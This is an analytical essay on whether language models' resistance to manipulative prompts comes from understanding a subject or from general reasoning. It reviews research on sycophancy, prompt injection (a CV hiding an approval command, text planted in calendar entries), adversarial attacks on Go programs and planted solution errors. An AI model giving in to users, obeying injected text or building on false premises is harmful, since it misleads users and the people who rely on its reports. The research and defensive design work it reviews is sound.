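A hint that cut the success rate from 90% to 40% scored 0.5. If the model solved a problem in only 10% of its attempts without a hint, no hint could score more than 0.1, so the training concentrated on problems that the model could solve but could also be misled about. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model's size. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also beat standard training without the hints. However, the training rewarded correct solutions, so the models may have resisted the hints better because they had become better at mathematics.

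### Answering as if the user had no opinion

Consistency training is a clearer case of resistance without added knowledge. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer a plain question. They then added a sentence in which the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to respond as it had without that sentence, which they could do without supplying the right answer.

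Before training any models this way, the researchers tested the idea by giving a small model questions that included the user's opinion and replacing its internal states with those from the plain questions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Consistency training then made several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, without lowering their scores on a test of general knowledge.

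This is a counterexample to a broad version of the necessity claim. A model that had only memorised "no" as the answer to the ice question could learn to repeat it to an insistent user without knowing why the water stays in the glass. But a model with a wrong answer would learn to repeat that too. Irpan and colleagues point out that the method strengthens good behaviours a model already has but doesn't teach it new ones. They also tested sycophancy only with users who suggested wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the models became less willing to accept a valid correction.

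### Separating commands from text

Some manipulative prompts come from someone other than the user or developer. A recruiter may have a language model score applications for an engineering job, and an applicant may hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. This is prompt injection, in which text the model should only read works as a command. The model can resist it by not following instructions in the CV, even if it doesn't know what makes a good engineer.

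*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which attackers type commands into web forms and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because commands and data reach it as one sequence of tokens.

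Developers can mark untrusted text or train models to prioritize the real instructions. David C expects these methods to reduce the risk but thinks they may never remove it, and therefore recommends safeguards outside the model. One is to let the system take only those actions that a person would be allowed to take while it reads that person's text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this kind. In one, an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss chooses its steps before it opens the calendar. Text hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. In another, a separate model reads each CV and can return only predefined items, such as years of experience. A dishonest applicant then can't affect how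 the system treats other CVs, but may still get the model to report too many years.

These designs protect the system's actions but don't ensure that its reports are true. Detecting that a 22-year-old can't have 15 years' experience as an engineer, for example, requires some knowledge of careers. The designs also work by limiting what the system can do, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

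Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give understanding a larger role in their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. If a customer ordered a meal and also asked for the money in the till, a drive-through worker wouldn't hand it over. In their view, people resist such requests because they know what is normal in a job, who is asking and when to stop and check. They say nobody knows whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can be made immune to prompt injection.

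A drive-through worker resists manipulation by understanding customers and scams, not food. A system with a narrow task may not need even that understanding. Schneier and Raghavan recommend training a drive-through system only on the language of food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. The manager would still need good judgement, but the system would need much less.

### Which of the five prompts each method covers

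One of the designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could also help with false premises and insistent users. The system turns the user's message into a short query, deletes the message and works from the query alone. For the ice question, the query might be "Does a full glass of fresh water with floating ice overflow?" The part of the system that answers would never receive the price of the glass or the user's insistence.

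But the query has to leave out the price and include the salt. A language model would need to know that salt matters to do this reliably. A fixed form with a space for the type of liquid would also work, but its designer would have needed to know that too.

| Method | Rewording | Irrelevant fact | Changed detail | False premise | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over part of the text | If few words change | If the certificate covers added words | No, and it may guarantee the old answer | If few words change | If the message is very short |
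| Training on altered examples | If training included similar rewordings | If training included similar distractions | Mainly for the kinds of edit used in training | Not tested in these studies | Yes, if the plain answer is right |
| Separating commands from text | No | Only if the query omits it | Only if the query keeps it | Only if the query omits it | Only if the query omits the insistence |

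A system can handle many prompt changes that leave the facts alone by ignoring part of its input, so the claim that it must understand the subject is too strong for those changes. The claim holds up better for the salt-water question, where ignoring more of the input doesn't help, and the methods that could help rely on someone having already worked out that the type of liquid matters.

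## Whether the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability

Someone has to work out that the type of liquid matters to the ice question, but the language model could do this itself. If a good enough reasoner can do the same for any subject, the need for understanding reduces to a need for general reasoning ability. More precisely, the claim is that once we know a model's general reasoning ability, knowing how well it understands a subject does not further help us predict how well it resists manipulative prompts about that subject. Understanding and resistance may still be strongly correlated, as long as reasoning ability explains the whole correlation.

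### Testing the reduction with correlations

Suppose researchers give many models three tests. One measures resistance to manipulative prompts about a subject (R), one measures understanding of that subject with plainly worded questions whose details have changed (D), and one measures general reasoning on unrelated problems (G). The partial correlation between R and D estimates how closely they are related among models with equal reasoning ability:

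(r_RD − r_RG × r_DG) / √((1 − r_RG²)(1 − r_DG²))

Say resistance has a correlation of 0.6 with understanding and 0.7 with reasoning, and understanding has a correlation of 0.8 with reasoning. The partial correlation is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.09

so almost all of the link between understanding and resistance would disappear. The reverse is not true, because reasoning would still have a partial correlation of 0.46 with resistance among models with equal understanding. These results would support the reduction. If the correlation between resistance and understanding were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.56, which would count strongly against it.

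Researchers would need nearly 90 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.3 from zero, and about 900 models to have the same chance with a partial correlation of 0.09.

Noisy tests can also make the reduction look false when it is true. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data in which hot weather raises both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, so the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduces it to 0.33. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because it makes the false link look more certain.

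A reasoning benchmark measures reasoning ability imperfectly. Suppose reasoning ability fully explains the correlation between understanding and resistance, and correlates at 0.7 with understanding and 0.8 with resistance. If only 70% of the variation in benchmark scores reflects real differences in reasoning, the partial correlation between understanding and resistance, controlling for those scores, would be about 0.28 instead of zero.

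A partial correlation of zero wouldn't settle the question either. Reasoning ability might produce both understanding and resistance, or understanding might improve a model's reasoning, which then produces resistance. Understanding would matter only in the second case, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing a causal arrow in this way leaves the correlations unchanged.

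### What a strong reasoner can work out

The best argument that the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability is that many prompts contain most of the information a model needs, so one general skill would cover all five versions of the ice question. If the question states the liquid's density, a model that knows why things float can derive the expression m/ρ_w − m/ρ. It can then see that the price of the glass isn't in the expression, and that a question about why fresh water overflows has a false premise. If a user insists on the wrong answer, the model can repeat the calculation.

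A language model that built a domain model when the question came up would still be relying on understanding, but developers wouldn't have to supply that understanding subject by subject. This fits the success of maximum reasoning on the logic puzzles Yang and colleagues used, which contain all the necessary facts.

### What reasoning can't supply

Other prompts depend on facts that nobody can deduce. Suppose a user says that paracetamol and amoxicillin cancel each other out, and asks how many hours to leave between them. The claim is false, and people often take the two together. But nothing in the question reveals this, and a model that has never learned how the drugs work could reason at length without discovering the error.

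A model that reasons well might notice that it doesn't know the facts, and either say so or look them up. Admitting ignorance avoids the false claim but doesn't correct it. Looking up the facts does correct it, but they then come from the search results. The requirement could therefore reduce to general reasoning ability only when the model has a search engine.

The board game Go provides a different kind of counterexample. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but it had played an enormous number of games and still missed something basic. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring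 KataGo into letting it capture a large, ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, which is its nearest equivalent to reasoning. The attacker still won 72% of the games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The search uses KataGo's own network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network evaluates rings wrongly, a longer search can repeat the mistake.

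Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo against nine successive attackers. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions.
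- They built a Go program on a different kind of network, and it lost to ring attacks too.

The successful attacks used rings of different shapes and sizes. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn each variation almost separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs lack a general concept of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily.

Go programs have no general reasoning ability, so their defeats don't refute the claim that the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability in language models. A general reasoner that lost a game this way might work out what had gone wrong, as people did. But the defeats show that a system can be superhuman on ordinary games while missing part of its domain model, and that more search only partly compensates.

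### How closely resistance follows capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely results on safety tests track general capability. They gave 26 chat models standard benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On a test of manipulative prompts, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to resist better.

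| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, sentence pairs chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, questions about common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE, questions with typos, rewording and added sentences | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++, a similar set made with stronger methods | 0.46 |
| Three sets of attacks on models' safety rules | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy, repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

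The fixed tests of wrong answers, in the first four rows, support to some extent the idea that the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability. Part of the reason may be that they mostly measure whether a model can do the task at all. Scores on the unaltered questions behind the two AdvGLUE tests correlated with capability at 0.62, about the same as scores on the altered ones.

The attacks on safety rules had no clear positive link with capability. With 26 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.39 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only one of the three correlations did. These tests also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than whether it answers correctly, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

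Ren and colleagues' results for image classifiers don't have this problem, because in both kinds of test the classifier has to give the right label. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on naturally confusing photos, but −0.42 with accuracy on photos that a program had altered to fool the classifier. A fixed test gets easier as models improve, while an adaptive attacker looks for whatever weaknesses remain.

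The sycophancy result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning brings resistance, since the more capable models were more sycophantic. Approval training can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −0.66, in base models, which have not had the further training used to make chat models. A more capable base model may be better at continuing a text in line with the opinions already in it. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold today.

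Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models were not consistently more robust unless developers had trained them for safety.

More recently, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on office work and software tasks that take many steps. They removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted false statements in places such as the user's request or a tool's description. On average, the models lost 22% of their score on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 26% on tasks involving software tools.

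More capable models tended to lose less of their score, but the link was weak. The published scores give rank correlations of about 0.30 for the professional tasks and 0.36 for the software tasks. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index, yet Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the professional tasks and Flash lost 46.6%.

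The models' robustness rankings on the two sets of tasks were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.05. If resistance depended only on a general ability, a model that was robust on one set should usually have been robust on the other. However, each set had only 25 tasks, so the rankings are noisy. For example, GLM-5.2 completed four of the software tasks before any changes and lost 56% of its score after the changes. If it had completed three, its loss would have been 41%.

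Xu and colleagues also read the reasoning and actions in 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed only after a change. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input. Reasoning ability can't help a model check a premise if nothing prompts it to check.

Avena and colleagues, whose probability problems included the reversed Monty Hall puzzle, also tested whether models would resist a wrong suggestion. They added a note that began "My take" and gave a wrong answer. The note cut accuracy by 11% on average when it included no argument, by 7% when it included a fallacious argument written for the purpose, and by 34% when the argument came from another model's real mistake on the same problem. All 16 model configurations were susceptible.

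Avena and colleagues report that resistance was only weakly correlated with accuracy before the suggestion, though they give no figure. Their measure may understate the link because it counts the percentage points of accuracy each model lost. If a model that starts at 84% and another that starts at 42% both lose a third of their right answers, the first loses 28 points and the second 14, so the more accurate model looks less resistant.

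The choice of reasoning test matters too. The models averaged 96% on textbook exercises in probability but only 59% on the counterintuitive problems. More than half of the configurations scored above 99% on the textbook exercises, so those scores can't show differences in reasoning between them.

These weak correlations count against the idea that reasoning ability alone determines resistance. None of the studies measured understanding separately, so they don't show that it explains the remaining variation. Differences in training, such as the consistency training that Irpan and colleagues tested, could also explain much of that variation.

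### Errors planted in a solution

The link with capability also depends on the kind of mistake a model has to catch. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish each one. They altered the solutions in five ways, with 100 problems for each. They defined robustness as a model's accuracy with the altered solution divided by its accuracy with the original, and estimated how much it rose with each tenfold increase in model size.

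| Change to the solution | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Gain in robustness per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic error | 18.0 | 0.194 |
| Different units | 8.6 | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 0.031 |
| A false claim by the problem's author | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0.4 | 0.006 |

When a solution contained a planted arithmetic error, small models often built on it. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected. In one problem, where the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, Gemini 3 Flash flagged a figure of $89 as an error and corrected it to $33.

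On the fitted line for false claims, robustness rises from 0.916 for a model with a billion parameters to 0.994 for one with a trillion, which removes about 93% of the shortfall from perfect robustness. This gain looks much smaller than the gain against arithmetic errors because false claims did less damage to begin with. The slopes are rough because the sizes of the commercial models are guesses.

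Some of the changes were too easy to resist to reveal much. One falsely claimed that three-quarters of 4,000 is −8,528, and another added steps to a solution but kept the correct final answer. The unit changes could instead penalize correct answers. Many questions didn't say which unit to use, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the right answer in seconds instead of minutes.

The results for arithmetic errors fit well with the idea that general reasoning ability is enough, since the model can find the mistake by redoing the calculation. But the problems require little knowledge beyond school arithmetic, so they can't show whether reasoning would be enough in medicine or law.

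### The same model on different subjects

One way to hold general reasoning ability fixed is to compare a single model's resistance across subjects. If the resistance differs, general reasoning ability can't be the reason.

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave 21 small models a few labelled examples in the prompt, reversed some of the labels and asked the models to classify new texts. They measured a model's robustness as the largest share of reversed labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. Models that couldn't do the task with correct labels had almost no robustness, and across all 21 models, the correlation between accuracy with correct labels and robustness was 0.90.

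Some of that correlation follows from the definition, because a model that scores below 70% with correct labels is already under the threshold before any labels are reversed. It still makes sense that competence is a precondition, since a model can't keep giving a correct answer that it couldn't produce in the first place. Among models that passed this threshold, larger ones did not always tolerate more reversed labels. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more than one with 7 billion.

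The smallest Qwen chat model was 18 times as sensitive to reversed labels when it judged whether texts were safe as when it judged whether film reviews were positive. Zhang and colleagues call its resistance on the reviews "pseudo-robustness", because the model was relying on what it already knew about sentiment instead of learning from the examples. This bears on whether the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability, because prior knowledge of a subject seems to have protected the model from misleading examples, while its reasoning ability was the same in both tasks.

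All the models in Marvin Slepian's study were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, which suggests the same conclusion. Neither result is conclusive, because the subjects differ in difficulty as well as in how much a model knows about them, and knowing a lot about film reviews might mean having a domain model or only a large stock of surface cues.

### When more time to reason helps and when it hurts

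Researchers can also do the opposite and keep a model's knowledge fixed while changing how much it reasons. Switching on test-time reasoning does this approximately, because the facts stored in the model stay the same. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that more test-time computation can reliably improve robustness.

Later results are more mixed. In tests by Avena and colleagues, reasoning gave no clear protection once the prompt included a wrong suggestion. In Humanity's First Exam, reasoning helped less with images than with text. It often made models worse on the altered puzzles used by Jang and colleagues.

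A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to catch them. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that spoils the answer, a chain of 20 steps is free of errors 82% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time. If the model catches nine in ten of its errors, the 100-step chain ends with no uncaught errors 90% of the time. Whether longer reasoning helps therefore depends heavily on how well the model checks its work, and the planted arithmetic errors show how much models differ in this.

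Checking each reasoning step doesn't help if the model has accepted a false claim as a premise, because every later step can be valid and still lead to the wrong answer.

Longer reasoning can also be a sign that a model is struggling. Xu and colleagues found that, after a change, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average per completed task. The typical task used about as many tokens as before, so a few very long attempts account for the increase.

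None of this directly tests whether the requirement reduces to general reasoning ability, because ability is different from effort. Writing more doesn't make a model better at reasoning, and a strong reasoner may need only a few lines to work out that the salt matters.

### Varying knowledge and reasoning separately

Few studies vary a model's knowledge of a subject and its reasoning ability independently. An experiment could do so with invented facts, which no model can have learned in advance.

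Researchers could make up a few hundred liquids, give each a name and a density, and take several versions of a language model that differ in reasoning ability. They would train copies of each version on one of three sets of texts:

- the density of every liquid, with an explanation of why things float
- bare answers, such as the statement that a full glass of a certain liquid overflows when the ice in it melts
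- unrelated material of the same length

They would then repeat the general reasoning tests to check that the new training had not changed the scores. Changing the model's knowledge while leaving its reasoning ability as it was would avoid the uncertainty about what causes what.

Copies trained on densities and copies trained on bare answers should both answer the plain questions correctly. The researchers would keep only the questions that both kinds answer correctly every time, then add irrelevant details, false premises and an insistent user. If resistance depends only on general reasoning ability, copies with equal reasoning scores should give in equally often, whichever set they learned from. If understanding the subject also helps, the copies trained on densities should give in less often.

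The researchers would need about 1,100 independent prompts per group to reliably detect a difference between 80% and 75% resistance. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two copies trained on the same texts can behave differently.

Researchers could test sensitivity with mixtures, such as a glass containing equal parts of a liquid that makes it overflow and one that doesn't. A copy that learned only the answers can't tell what will happen, however well it reasons, because the result depends on two densities it has never seen. The researchers could then state both densities in the prompt. If the best reasoners among the copies trained on unrelated material did as well as the copies that had studied the liquids, they would have built the domain model while answering. If only the best reasoners could do this, the requirement would reduce to general reasoning ability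 for strong models given the facts, but not for weaker ones.
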